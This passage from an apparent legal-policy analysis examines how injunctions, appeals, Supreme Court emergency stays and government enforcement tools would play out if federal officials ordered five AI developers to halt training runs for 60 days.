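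The five developers in the example order probably could not bring a class action, because they can all sign the same complaint. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a class only if it is so large that naming every member as a plaintiff would be impractical. The rule sets no fixed minimum, but judges usually want about 40 members.

Class actions would help challengers if an order covered thousands of businesses. They can also speed up a challenge to a replacement order. In August 2026 the President issued a second, narrower citizenship order. In *CASA, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland blocked it for an existing class on 2 September, 22 days after the government published it. If officials lost in court and reissued a broad halt, as the Interior Department did with its drilling moratorium, an existing class might be able to challenge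 the new order.

Courts may not keep allowing this shortcut. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* notes that some courts and commentators question how far judges may speed up certification or protect a class they have not yet certified. Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that the universal injunction would "return from the grave" if judges certified nationwide classes carelessly. Class members also take a risk, because a final judgment for the government binds them all.

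### States and trade associations

States can get nationwide relief quickly. Washington and three other states sued over the citizenship order the day after the President signed it and got a nationwide TRO two days later. After the Supreme Court sent the state cases back in *CASA*, the states argued that they still needed nationwide protection because families move across state lines. The appeals courts in San Francisco and Boston both left nationwide injunctions in place.

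California would find it much harder to make that argument about a halt in training. It could claim lost tax revenue, but courts usually treat such losses as too indirect. The state would have a much better claim if a state university had to stop a large training run. But an injunction that released only the university would give the state complete relief, so the judge would have no reason to release A to D as well.

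A trade association can sue on behalf of its members, which might suit a developer that wants to train but does not want to be seen suing the President. The Maine case shows that this can work when the APA applies, but it is less certain without the APA. The justices left open whether an injunction can protect members whom the complaint does not identify. In July 2025 a judge in New York narrowed an injunction won by the National Job Corps Association, which represents operators of federal job-training centres, so that it covered only the plaintiffs. An association could hardly keep a developer anonymous anyway, because the emergency order would have only five addressees and the judge would want to know which members had stopped a run and what that was costing them.

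### If only developer A wins

Suppose none of these routes works, and on day 10 a judge in San Francisco grants an injunction that protects only A. B to E remain bound by the order until they win relief of their own, while A restarts its run from the saved copy.

A's victory does not entitle B to the same result. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Normally, a party that has lost an issue in a final judgment may have to accept that result when a new plaintiff raises the same issue, but the Supreme Court exempted the federal government from that rule in 1984. The government could therefore repeat against B the arguments that failed against A.

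In practice, B, C and D could probably get their own injunctions within days of asking. Their cases would normally go to A's judge, who has already read the evidence and would be unlikely to rule differently on the law. E would have to persuade a different judge in Texas.

The offshore wind cases suggest how long firms might wait for injunctions when they sue separately. After the first of the five projects won its injunction, two more won theirs within four days, the fourth after 15 days and the last after 21. The table applies those gaps to the example order and compares the result with other outcomes. A full halt would stop training for 60 days at each of the five firms, a total of 300 developer-days.

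| Outcome | Developer-days of halt | Share of the full halt |
|---|---|---|
| A wins on day 10; B to E never sue | 250 | 83% |
| A wins on day 10; the others follow at the same intervals as the wind farms | 93 | 31% |
| A to D win together on day 10; E wins on day 20 | 60 | 20% |
| A judge suspends the order for all five on day 10 | 50 | 17% |

If all five firms are willing to sue and have a good case, *CASA* preserves between 10 and 43 of the halt's 300 developer-days. That helps the government, but most of the halt stays in force only if firms B to E do not sue.

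They would have strong reasons not to wait. If B's idle chips cost it as much as E's, $4.8 million a day, waiting out the remaining 50 days would cost $240 million, far more than any lawsuit. A would also pull ahead in the meantime. Companies have sued for themselves when they had to. After the appeals court in the tariff litigation rejected an injunction covering every importer, Costco and many other importers filed their own suits to protect their refunds.

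But *CASA* makes it harder for a developer to benefit from a rival's lawsuit. Before the ruling, B could have stayed on good terms with the White House, let A sue, and resumed training when A won. Now B probably has to become a plaintiff itself. A developer that sells a lot to the government, or hopes for a favourable decision on something else, might prefer to comply and negotiate for a few weeks, as Anthropic did in June.

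A judge might also hesitate to free A from the order while its competitor B remains bound. The unfairness to B is no longer a reason to protect B, because the majority in *CASA* regarded equal treatment as a policy argument that could not expand the courts' power. It could conceivably be a reason to deny A relief, if the judge thought a partial halt would reward the most aggressive firm and push the others into a race. But this seems a weak reason to keep A under an order that is probably unlawful, since B can ask for the same relief the next morning.

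A judge is likely to worry more about the danger itself. In the citizenship case, narrower injunctions were supposed to let the government enforce its policy against everyone they didn't cover. A halt that still binds four of five developers may achieve much less than four-fifths of its purpose. If all five training runs were equally risky, exempting one developer would restore about a fifth of the danger. But if the exempted developer's run was the largest and the main reason for the order, exempting it could restore nearly all of the danger, and the injunction's narrow scope would not reassure the judge much.

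When the Supreme Court suspends (stays) an injunction in one case, it expects lower courts to take that into account in similar ones. In a September 2026 dispute over postal ballots, the U.S. government's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Application for Stay* (2026) claimed that a stay in one case would require the courts in Washington to grant a matching stay "immediately" in parallel suits. If that is right, a Supreme Court order against A could quickly stop B to E as well, even though A's injunction frees only A.

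### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

Developer A may not own the chips it trains on. The example order binds only developers, so A's cloud provider could resume work as soon as A did. But a broader order might also forbid cloud companies from hosting large training runs, or chip makers from supplying chips for them. An injunction that protected only A would then be nearly useless, because no one could lawfully rent A the chips.

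A judge could deal with this by barring officials from punishing anyone for supplying A's run. This fits the complete-relief principle fairly well, since without it A's injunction would be useless to A, and the supplier benefits only incidentally. The order would not let the same cloud company host B. A provider knows which customer is running which job, so a judge can easily separate A's work from everyone else's. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote separately in *CASA* to stress these limits, would let relief extend to other people only when it is "all but impossible" to confine it to the plaintiffs.

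A could avoid most of the argument by persuading its cloud provider to join the lawsuit. The injunction would then protect the provider directly, and the provider could ask the judge to enforce it. Otherwise, a large cloud company with government contracts might decline to host A's run even after A won.

### Where CASA would matter more

*CASA* is a modest obstacle for five rich companies with lawyers on call. It would be a larger one if the government wrote the halt more broadly, for example by barring anyone from renting more than a certain amount of compute. Such an order might cover thousands of start-ups, universities and hospitals, most of which could not afford an emergency lawsuit. Before *CASA*, one of them could have won an injunction protecting them all, but that protection would now require a section 705 stay or a class action.

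Thousands of compute users would at least be numerous enough for a class. In the D.C. Circuit, only one member of a class seeking an injunction needs standing, meaning an injury that entitles it to sue, according to the National Law Review's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter* (2026). But the government could argue that the members have too little in common, because a hospital analysing scans and a start-up training a frontier model pose very different risks. If the New Hampshire case is a guide, even a well-prepared legal team might need about two weeks, nearly a quarter of the order's duration, to win protection for the class.

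Customers are in an even weaker position, as Legion LegalTech's suit over the June export letter shows. If Legion had won an injunction before the department withdrew the controls, complete relief for Legion would have meant letting Anthropic serve Legion, including its Canadian developers, and no one else. Anthropic might well have declined to switch Fable 5 back on for a single small customer. The other customers could not have relied on section 705 and would have needed a class action or their own lawsuits.

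## Appeals and the Supreme Court's emergency docket

Whichever side loses before the district judge will probably appeal within hours. A full appeal takes months, so for a 60-day order the more urgent question is whether the halt applies in the meantime, which a higher court can decide in days. If A wins an injunction and a higher court suspends it, A has to stop training again, even though no court has found the halt lawful.

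### Appealing a TRO

Appeals courts can review orders that grant or refuse injunctions, but generally not TROs, which are supposed to expire before an appeal could be decided. If a judge in San Francisco grants A a TRO on Saturday, the government may have to comply with it until the injunction hearing, unless its lawyers persuade an appeals court that the TRO is in effect an injunction.

Lawyers appealing a temporary restraining order (TRO) would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a dispute over teacher-training grants. The judge issued a 14-day TRO on 10 March 2025 and later extended it to 7 April. The government failed to get a stay from the appeals court in Boston and applied to the Supreme Court on 26 March. On 4 April five justices treated the TRO as an appealable injunction and suspended it. They said it had many of the hallmarks of a preliminary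 injunction and that the government had strongly challenged its legal basis. They also thought the government was unlikely to recover grant money once it had paid it out. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the TRO had only three days left to run and that the judge had already held the injunction hearing.

Officials defending a halt could make a similar argument about training, because a court cannot undo what a model learns while a TRO blocks the halt. A TRO renewed once would also use up 28 of the halt order's 60 days, which makes the TRO look much less temporary. An appeals court might well agree to hear the appeal.

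But even a successful challenge to a TRO can take weeks. In *Trump v. J.G.G.*, a judge issued a TRO against deportations under the wartime law later at issue in *A.A.R.P.*, and the U.S. Supreme Court threw it out 23 days later. The grants case took 25 days. On that timetable, a TRO granted on day 2 would let A train until day 27, and the halt would then bind A for the last 33 days. In another case from early 2025, the President had fired Hampton Dellinger, who ran an agency that protects federal whistleblowers, and a judge issued a TRO that put him back in his job. The Supreme Court left that TRO in place and put off deciding the government's application until the TRO was due to expire.

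A developer refused a TRO has the same difficulty. It can appeal only if the refusal amounts to denying an injunction and could have serious, perhaps irreparable consequences. In *A.A.R.P.*, which involved men facing deportation, the Supreme Court held that a judge's failure to act for a little over 14 hours met this test. A developer would have a much weaker claim to such treatment, and would probably do better to press for an early injunction hearing.

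### Asking for a stay

If A wins a preliminary injunction, the government can appeal immediately, but the injunction remains in force unless a court suspends it. The government normally has to ask the judge who issued the injunction to suspend it before asking a higher court. Most judges refuse quickly, but some allow a short delay, as Judge Lin did when she postponed her injunction for Anthropic by seven days.

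The government then asks three appeals judges for a stay, and usually for an administrative stay while they consider it. The judges can grant an administrative stay within hours because they don't have to find that the government is likely to win. No rule limits how long it can last. In a 2024 dispute over a Texas immigration law, Justice Barrett warned appeals courts against using administrative stays to put off ruling on the stay request itself. Still, a week-long administrative stay would let officials enforce a week of a 60-day halt, just as a ruling in their favor would.

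For the longer stay, judges apply the test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). They ask whether the party that wants the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. The *Winter* test for an injunction uses nearly the same four factors, but there A had to show that the order was probably unlawful, whereas here the government has to show that it will probably win the appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that requirement in *CASA*.

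The government has an advantage in showing irreparable harm. The Court's conservative majority often reasons that blocking a president's policy is itself an injury that is hard to repair. Justice Sotomayor told an audience in Alabama that this presumption leads to more emergency relief because the other side has "a much harder time" (Whitehurst, 2026, *Trump administration's volume of emergency docket appeals 'unprecedented,' Sotomayor says*). In a case over a halt order, the government might not need the presumption, because it would be claiming a physical danger, which is a more serious injury than a delay to its policy.

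A developer that loses in the district court would have to ask for an injunction pending appeal, because a stay of the ruling would leave the halt order in force. xAI got such an injunction from the Eighth Circuit 28 days after it lost in Minnesota. The Supreme Court grants these injunctions only when the applicant's legal rights are "indisputably clear", a harder test than the government has to meet for a stay.

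If an agency signed the order and the APA applies, A could avoid that test by asking a higher court to suspend the order itself under section 705. The Supreme Court did this in February 2016, when it suspended President Obama's Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations, before any lower court had ruled on whether the plan was lawful. The justices took about two weeks to decide. Experts consulted by ProPublica trace the modern use of the emergency docket to that decision.

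### From the appeals court to the justices

An emergency application to the Supreme Court goes first to the circuit justice, who handles applications from a particular group of states. In recent years Justice Elena Kagan has handled those from California, and Justice Samuel Alito has handled those from Texas. The circuit justice can grant an administrative stay alone, set a deadline for the other side's response, and refer the application to the full Court, where five votes decide it.

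The justices usually give the other side about a week to respond. In three cases from summer 2025 listed by Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, the challengers had seven, seven and nine days. The government then replies, and the Court rules whenever it is ready.

The table gives rough times for each step, based on the recent cases described here.

| Step | Usual time | Example |
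|---|---|---|
| Trial judge rules on a stay | Same day to 3 days | |
| Appeals court grants an administrative stay | Same day to 2 days | Emergency tariffs, 2025: 1 day |
| Appeals court rules on a longer stay | 1 to 3 weeks | Emergency tariffs, 2025: 13 days after the trial court's ruling |
| Government applies to the Supreme Court | 1 to 5 days later | Teacher-training grants, 2025: 5 days |
| Other side responds | 4 to 9 days | Education Department layoffs, 2025: 7 days |
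| Supreme Court rules | 3 to 43 days after the application | Consumer-safety commissioners, 2025: 21 days |

The justices can move faster than the middle of these ranges suggests. In a long-running case over deporting migrants to countries other than their own, the appeals court in Boston lifted a stay late on 22 September 2026, which put a ruling against the policy into effect. RadarOnline's *Justice Jackson Warns SCOTUS Emergency Docket Could Become 'End-Run' Around Lower Courts* (2026), citing court documents, reports that the government said it had to cancel a flight carrying 70 people. The government applied to the Supreme Court on 24 September. Jackson, the circuit justice, did not grant an administrative stay but asked for a response within four days. The justices granted a stay on 29 September and scheduled oral argument for December, according to *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*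 (2026) by the law professor Stephen Vladeck. The policy had been blocked for about a week.

### The government's record since January 2025

The Trump administration filed its 41st emergency application to the Supreme Court on 28 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years. If a judge blocked a halt order, the Trump administration would very likely ask the Court to intervene.

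Counts of how often the Trump administration wins differ. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, found that the Court granted relief in 19 of the 21 Trump applications with a clear outcome, or 90 per cent. One of the two refusals was Trump's personal request, made before he took office, to stop his sentencing in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* covers the year to January 2026 and reports 21 favourable orders out of 27, or 78 per cent. Both counts exclude applications that the Court deferred.

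The newest count is much lower. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, an automated tally of the Court's docket, shows the federal government winning 6 of 12 rulings in the year to 20 October 2026. The tally seems to miss some grants, because it lists 10 for the federal government among cases with 2024–25 docket numbers, while Davis's list has 14. The government's recent success rate is therefore probably above half, though it has also lost some important cases. On 14 September 2026, for example, the Court stopped new Postal Service rules on voting by mail, as ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court* reports.

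These percentages are not the chance that the justices would revive a blocked halt order, because the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, chooses which defeats to bring to the Court and can leave out weak cases. He would have less choice about a halt order if the White House had called the matter an emergency.

Davis's list contains 20 applications that the administration filed after the inauguration and that the justices granted or refused. The median time from filing to ruling was 18 days, with a range of 3 to 43 days. Supreme Court Report gives a median of 14 days for the 2025–26 docket year and 9 days since then, but its figures cover all applicants, including those whose requests a single justice turned down.

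Those figures leave out the time spent in the appeals court. The Supreme Court's stay came 40 days after the trial judge's ruling in the consumer-safety case, 47 days after in a case about mass layoffs across the government, and 53 days after in the Education Department case. If a judge blocked the example order on day 21, a stay that took even 40 days would come after the order had expired. Government lawyers would certainly try to move faster, and lower courts would probably let them, but they would have to be much faster than in those three cases.

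The Court can also delay its decision, which helps the side that won in the lower court. In September 2025 the government asked it to suspend an injunction that kept Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve. Thirteen days later the justices deferred the application until they could hear argument in January, which left her in her post (Executive Functions). They took 67 days to rule on the President's request to deploy the National Guard in Illinois, which they refused on 23 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025*. A similar delay in a case about a training halt would last longer than the halt itself.

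### How an interim order affects other cases

A stay from the Supreme Court usually lasts until the appeal is over and the justices have either refused to hear the case or decided it. A 60-day order would expire before then, so the stay would cover the rest of the order's term. The stay can also affect other developers' lawsuits.

On 23 July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended a Maryland judge's ruling that had reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The President had fired them without the cause that the law requires. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court had let him keep officials of two other agencies out of their jobs during their lawsuits. Even so, the Maryland judge had reinstated the commissioners. In its *Boyle* order, which was about a page long, the Court wrote that its interim orders do not settle the legal question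 but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

So a trial judge can still think the government will lose in the end, but in a similar case should weigh the harms as the justices did. If the Court suspended A's injunction because it thought training too dangerous to allow during the lawsuit, E would have to argue in Texas that its case was different because its model was smaller or its safeguards were better. The ruling would also help the government defend a second 60-day order when the first expired.

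A month after *Boyle*, the justices relied on their April order about teacher training to let the government cancel research grants from the National Institutes of Health. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, complained that the trial judge had failed to follow that order.

Following an earlier order is hard when the justices have not explained it. Judge Susan Illston, who heard the layoffs case, said there was "little precedent to follow" where the Supreme Court had given no reasons for a stay, Bloomberg Law reported. In *Boyle*, Kagan criticized the Court more harshly for "layering nothing on nothing", because the majority's only stated basis was *Wilcox*, which contained just a few sentences of reasoning. She had warned in the teacher-training case that the Court is more likely to make mistakes with thin briefs, no oral argument and little time to think.

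Defenders answer that somebody has to decide which rule applies during years of litigation. Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* notes that leaving a challenged policy in force may mean years of illegal action, while blocking it may frustrate an elected president for much of his term. Kavanaugh has argued that the Supreme Court will often have to make this choice and that its orders provide clarity and uniformity, according to CBS News. The justices sometimes explain their orders, as they did in seven pages in September 2026 when they let the government link a citizenship database to Social Security records (Vladeck (2026), in *253. Introducing “The Court We Need”*).

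Kavanaugh's argument for uniformity has some force here, since it would make little sense to address a common danger by putting five developers under five different rules. But an order without an explanation would provide little of the clarity he wants. Developers and the officials drafting the next order would not know whether the justices thought the Defense Production Act covered training, or only that a pause would do less harm than a catastrophe.

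### Steel, 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman feared the strike would cut off supplies to the troops, and late on 8 April he ordered Commerce Secretary Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night to ask for a temporary restraining order. Another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, held a hearing the next day and denied the request, partly because he thought the companies could recover damages later.

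The companies had more success with Judge David Pine, who ruled on 29 April that the seizure was unlawful and signed an injunction the next day. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended it the same day by five votes to four. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to take the case before the appeals court had decided it. The justices kept the injunction suspended but barred Sawyer from changing the workers' pay and conditions without the companies' agreement. They heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June.

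The seizure lasted 55 days, and the companies' injunction was in force for less than one of them. On the same timeline, a 60-day halt would bind developers for about 55 days before the Supreme Court declared it unlawful.

That case reached a final ruling exceptionally fast because the justices skipped the appeals court, which they can still do. In *Boyle*, Kavanaugh wanted to take the case immediately as well as grant the stay, because a long-standing precedent was at stake. The condition about wages may also be useful in a training dispute. For example, a court that restored a halt could require officials to let a developer keep testing the half-finished model, or to review the developer's case every two weeks.

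### Tariffs, 2025 and 2026

President Trump announced his broadest emergency tariffs under IEEPA on 2 April 2025, and customs officers began collecting them three days later. A group of small importers sued in the Court of International Trade on 14 April. The court refused a temporary restraining order on 22 April but ruled for the importers on 28 May. It gave the government ten days to comply.

The government never had to comply, because the appeals court for trade cases granted an administrative stay the next day and on 10 June extended the suspension for the length of the appeal. A judge in Washington had also granted an injunction to Learning Resources, an educational toy company, but immediately put it on hold. On 29 August the appeals court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in place while the government sought Supreme Court review. The justices heard argument on 5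 November, and in late December the Washington Examiner's *Trump faces more tough decisions at the Supreme Court* still listed the tariffs among the decisions to come.

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had collected them for 321 days, including 268 after the first court found them unlawful. The President replaced them almost at once with a 10 per cent tariff under another statute. A panel of the trade court later struck down the new tariff too, but its order protected only two importing companies and Washington State.

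The importers eventually won, but the tariffs stayed in force throughout the appeals. That is tolerable for a tax because the government can refund the money with interest, a point its lawyers relied on when they asked for the stays. The government cannot give a developer back two months of lost training time, so a stay that kept a halt order in force would be harder to justify than the tariff stays were, unless the judges worried more about the danger of the training run.

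### The example order, on and off

When a court stays an injunction against the halt order, the government can enforce the order again without issuing a new one. The duty to stop never ended, because the injunction only kept officials from enforcing it. If the stay ends, A can train again.

Suppose A sues over the first weekend and fails to get a TRO, but wins a preliminary injunction on day 21, the median for the federal cases counted earlier. The government appeals, and the Ninth Circuit grants an administrative stay two days later. After another week, it refuses a longer stay. The government applies to the Supreme Court on day 31 and waits the median 18 days for a ruling.

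| Day | Event | Is A bound afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials serve the order | Yes |
| 21 | Trial judge grants an injunction | No |
| 23 | Ninth Circuit grants an administrative stay | Yes |
| 30 | Ninth Circuit refuses a longer stay | No |
| 49 | Supreme Court suspends the injunction | Yes |
| 60 | The order expires | No |

The order binds A for three periods of 21, 7 and 11 days, which add up to 39 of the halt's 60 days, or 65 per cent. A can train in the two gaps between them, which last two days and 19 days. The Supreme Court's stay comes 28 days after the injunction, a little slower than in the teacher-training case and much faster than in *Boyle*.

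Small changes after day 21 substantially alter how long the order binds A. If the Ninth Circuit grants the longer stay, the order binds A for 58 of the 60 days. If the Ninth Circuit refuses but the circuit justice grants an administrative stay on day 31, and the full Court then grants the government's application, the order binds A for 57 days. If the justices take five days, as they did in the deportation case in September 2026, it binds A for 52. If they refuse the application, or postpone it as they did for Lisa Cook, it binds A for 28. The trial judge's ruling is the same in every version, so the appeals alone make a difference of up to 30 days, half the length of the halt.

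## What the government can do if a firm refuses

The timetable for A assumes that it stops training whenever the order binds it. Suppose E refuses and is still training at midnight on Friday. Officials cannot fine E or jail its executives that night on their own authority. They can begin a prosecution or a penalty case, which would almost certainly outlast the 60-day order, or ask a judge to order E to stop, which might take a weekend. A judge's order is much more dangerous to ignore than an official's, so government lawyers would probably ask for one almost at once.

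### Defying an official and defying a judge

Two Supreme Court cases about the same march show the difference. In April 1963, civil rights leaders in Birmingham, Alabama, planned to march against segregation. A city ordinance required a permit, which the city refused to give them, and a state judge who had heard only the city's side issued an injunction against marching without one. Martin Luther King Jr. and others marched anyway. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Court voted 5–4 to uphold their five-day jail sentences for contempt. The majority accepted that the injunction raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the marchers should have asked a court to lift it before disobeying it.

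The city had also prosecuted one of the marchers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the ordinance itself. In that case he could argue that the ordinance was unconstitutional, and in 1969 the Supreme Court agreed and threw out his conviction.

Under the principle in *Walker*, known as the collateral bar rule, a person charged with criminal contempt generally cannot escape punishment by showing that the court order was wrong. There are narrow exceptions for cases where the court plainly had no jurisdiction, where the order is transparently invalid, and perhaps where the court delayed ruling on a request to lift the order.

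The rule applies to short emergency orders too. In November 1946 the government was running the country's coal mines, which it had seized after a strike, and the miners' union threatened to strike again. On 18 November, the day the government sued, a judge issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) against the strike. The miners walked out anyway, and on 4 December the judge fined the union $3.5 million. The union's leader, John L. Lewis, ended the strike three days later. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the union had to obey the TRO while the judge decided whether he had the power to issue it. The Court cut the fine to $700,000, with the other $2.8 million due only if the union disobeyed again.

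The collateral bar rule does not protect a halt order signed by the Commerce Secretary. The rule exists because courts settle disputes over what the law requires, which they could not do if the losing side were free to overrule the judge. In a dispute over a halt order, the Secretary is one of the sides. If prosecutors later charge E with violating the order, E can argue that the DPA did not authorise it, and if the court agrees, E has committed no crime. Congress can remove this defence if it gives people another fair chance to challenge an order. It did so for wartime price controls, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Title I of the DPA does not remove the defence.

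E would still be in this position if it asked for a TRO on Saturday and lost, because the judge would have declined to protect E but would not have ordered it to stop. E would risk contempt only if the government then sought and got an order against it.

### How large the penalties are

The statute that best fits a training halt has the weakest penalties.

| Statute | Maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation | Maximum civil penalty |
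|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | $10,000 and one year in prison | None |
| IEEPA | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $377,700, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more |
| ECRA | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $374,474, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, plus loss of export privileges |

The civil figures date from January 2025, and agencies normally adjust them for inflation each year.

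If idle chips would cost E $4.8 million a day, a $10,000 fine equals about three minutes of lost computing. But a general law on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the DPA's maximum for a company to $200,000 for this class of offence, or to twice what the company gained from the crime. If E gained 60 days of computing worth $288 million, the maximum would be $576 million. Prosecutors would have to prove that gain to a jury, and E would argue that nobody can value a half-trained model. Executives may worry more about the possible year in prison than about the fines.

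Whether fines increase daily depends on what counts as one violation. The DPA sets no daily fine. Prosecutors might charge each day of training as a separate crime, while E would argue that the whole run is a single crime. IEEPA penalties apply to transactions, so each payment E makes to a foreign-owned supplier, if it has one, might count as a violation.

Penalties could grow fastest under the ECRA, because each release of controlled technology to a foreign employee can be a separate violation. If 100 foreign researchers each worked on a restricted run once a day for 60 days, that would be 6,000 violations, with a maximum civil penalty of about $2.2 billion.

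Actual penalties are much smaller and come much later. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over 429 alleged shipments to the Chinese company Huawei. The penalty, then the Commerce Department's largest stand-alone one of its kind, came about 19 months after the last shipment. E could finish its run, release the model and earn a good deal from it before paying any penalty.

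### When the threat itself is unlawful

Very heavy penalties can deter a company from challenging a law. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had cut railway rates by statute. A railway that broke the law to challenge the rates in court risked enormous fines, and its employees risked prison. The Supreme Court held the penalties unconstitutional because in practice they denied the company access to the courts.

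*Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) shows how hard that argument has become to win. A mining company objected to posting the names of two union officials as its miners' representatives, and wanted a district court to rule before it had to choose between posting them and risking fines of up to $5,000 a day. The Supreme Court refused because the fines would become payable only after full review, and because obeying was not onerous enough to make the choice intolerable.

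A halt order falls between these cases. Stopping a large run costs far more than putting up a notice, but E can obey the order and sue on the same Friday night, so the penalties for disobeying don't deter it from suing. A claim under *Young* would therefore probably fail.

E might do better to ask only for protection from the fines that build up while it sues. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), the Court said that a laundry with reasonable grounds for its challenge should not have to pay such fines, even if it lost. A judge who granted E the same protection would remove much of the pressure to stop training while leaving the halt order formally in force. But the laundry could get a court to review its rates only by disobeying the order that set them. A judge could find that E had another way to get review and should have stopped training while it pursued it.

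### Asking a judge to order the stop

The government's best tool under the DPA is section 706 (50 U.S.C. 4556), which is unrelated to section 706 of the Communications Act. It lets the President ask a court to stop anyone who has violated the DPA or is about to. Under the statute, once the President shows this, an injunction or restraining order "shall be granted without bond".

The word "shall" does not guarantee the government an injunction. The Supreme Court considered nearly identical language in the wartime price-control law in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), where a Washington department store had overcharged customers by mistake and had worked hard to fix the problem. The Court held that the judge could still refuse an injunction. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it again required a federal agency to meet the ordinary test for an injunction unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.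 A judge would have much less sympathy for a firm that openly refused to stop than for the department store, but would still want to know whether the DPA covers training at all, since E cannot violate the act by ignoring an order that the act does not authorise.

Judges can move very fast when the government claims a grave danger. In March 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge in Milwaukee issued a TRO the next day and a preliminary injunction 17 days after that. He had doubts about restraining the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. By then the magazine had waited about six months without a final ruling. E would have a weaker speech claim than a magazine, but the government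 had a statute written for nuclear secrets and has nothing so specific for AI.

If government lawyers filed on Saturday, they could plausibly have a temporary restraining order by Monday or Tuesday. If E ignored that too, they would return to the same judge for a contempt hearing, perhaps within a few days. A judge can set a daily fine that stops when the company obeys, and can jail executives until they comply. Punishment for past disobedience takes longer. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in fines because a judge had imposed them without a jury trial for widespread breaches of a complicated injunction. A short order to end one specified training run would be easier to enforce.

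The type of contempt also affects what E owes if it later wins. If a higher court finds that the injunction was wrongful, E normally no longer owes fines meant to force it to obey, but penalties for criminal contempt remain. E could therefore prove in November that the halt was unlawful and still be punished for training in October in violation of a judge's order.

Holding someone in contempt doesn't always make them obey a court order. When air traffic controllers began an illegal strike on 3 August 1981, a federal judge held their union in contempt within a day. Most of the strikers stayed out anyway, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. A developer with a few executives and a known bank account should be easier to coerce than thousands of strikers, but it might consider the first fines small compared with the value of a lead in AI.

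### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order lets the Commerce Department bar a company from exporting without going to court first. Under 15 C.F.R. 766.24, the department's export-enforcement chief can issue one without notice if it is necessary to prevent an imminent violation of the export rules. The order takes effect immediately, lasts up to 180 days, and can be renewed. The company can appeal within the department, and the rules allow about three weeks for a decision. The department has used these orders against American firms. In June 2022 it issued one against three related businesses in North Carolina that it accused of sending technical drawings of rocket and satellite parts to China for 3-D printing.

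Officials might need between a day and a week to prepare a denial order, depending on how much evidence they had already collected. The order would cover only goods and technology that leave the country or have left it, so E could go on training in Texas with chips it already had there. It would put pressure on E through its foreign business, since E could no longer send restricted technology to overseas data centres. Other companies would also become wary of helping E.

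If the halt rests on the DPA, continuing to train does not violate the export rules, so officials would need a separate export offence. An "is informed" letter would supply one, at least if E kept foreign researchers on a restricted run.

### Suppliers

If E rents its chips, the government may not need E's cooperation. Officials could serve a second order on E's cloud provider, which could lock E out within minutes. Section 707 of the DPA would protect the provider from having to pay E damages, even if a court later found the order invalid. The provider could also challenge the order in court, but it has less reason to than E because it can rent the chips to someone else.

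Sometimes a request is enough to make a supplier cut off a customer. In late 2010, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman asked Amazon why it was hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Amazon removed the site about a day later, though it said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied acting because of the inquiry. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried sex ads. Both did so within days. Five months later an appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop, because he had used his office to threaten the site's suppliers over lawful speech. Training a model is less like speech than advertising is, so E might not get even that late remedy.

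None of this works if E trains in its own data centre. Stopping deliveries of new chips would leave the installed ones running, and a training run would slow only as parts failed and were not replaced. The government may also be unable to cut off E's electricity, because federal emergency powers over the grid exist to keep power flowing and are hard to read as permission to disconnect one customer. A 2025 Texas law allows cuts to some very large new users, but only during a power shortage. Some AI data centres also generate their own power.

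The estimates below count from when officials learn that E has refused. They are based on the cases above because nobody has tried any of these measures on an AI training run.

| Tool | Days until it binds or bites | Would it end E's run? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution or civil penalties | Several months to years | Only if the prospect frightens E |
| TRO under the DPA | 1 to 4 | Yes, if E obeys the judge |
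| Contempt, if E ignores the TRO | Another 2 to 19 | Probably |
| Temporary denial order | 1 to 7 | Not directly |
| Order to a cloud provider | 1 to 3 | Yes, if E rents its chips |
| Stopping chip deliveries | 1 to 3 to issue, then weeks to have any effect | Probably not within 60 days |
| Cutting the power | No clear federal route | Only if E cannot generate its own |

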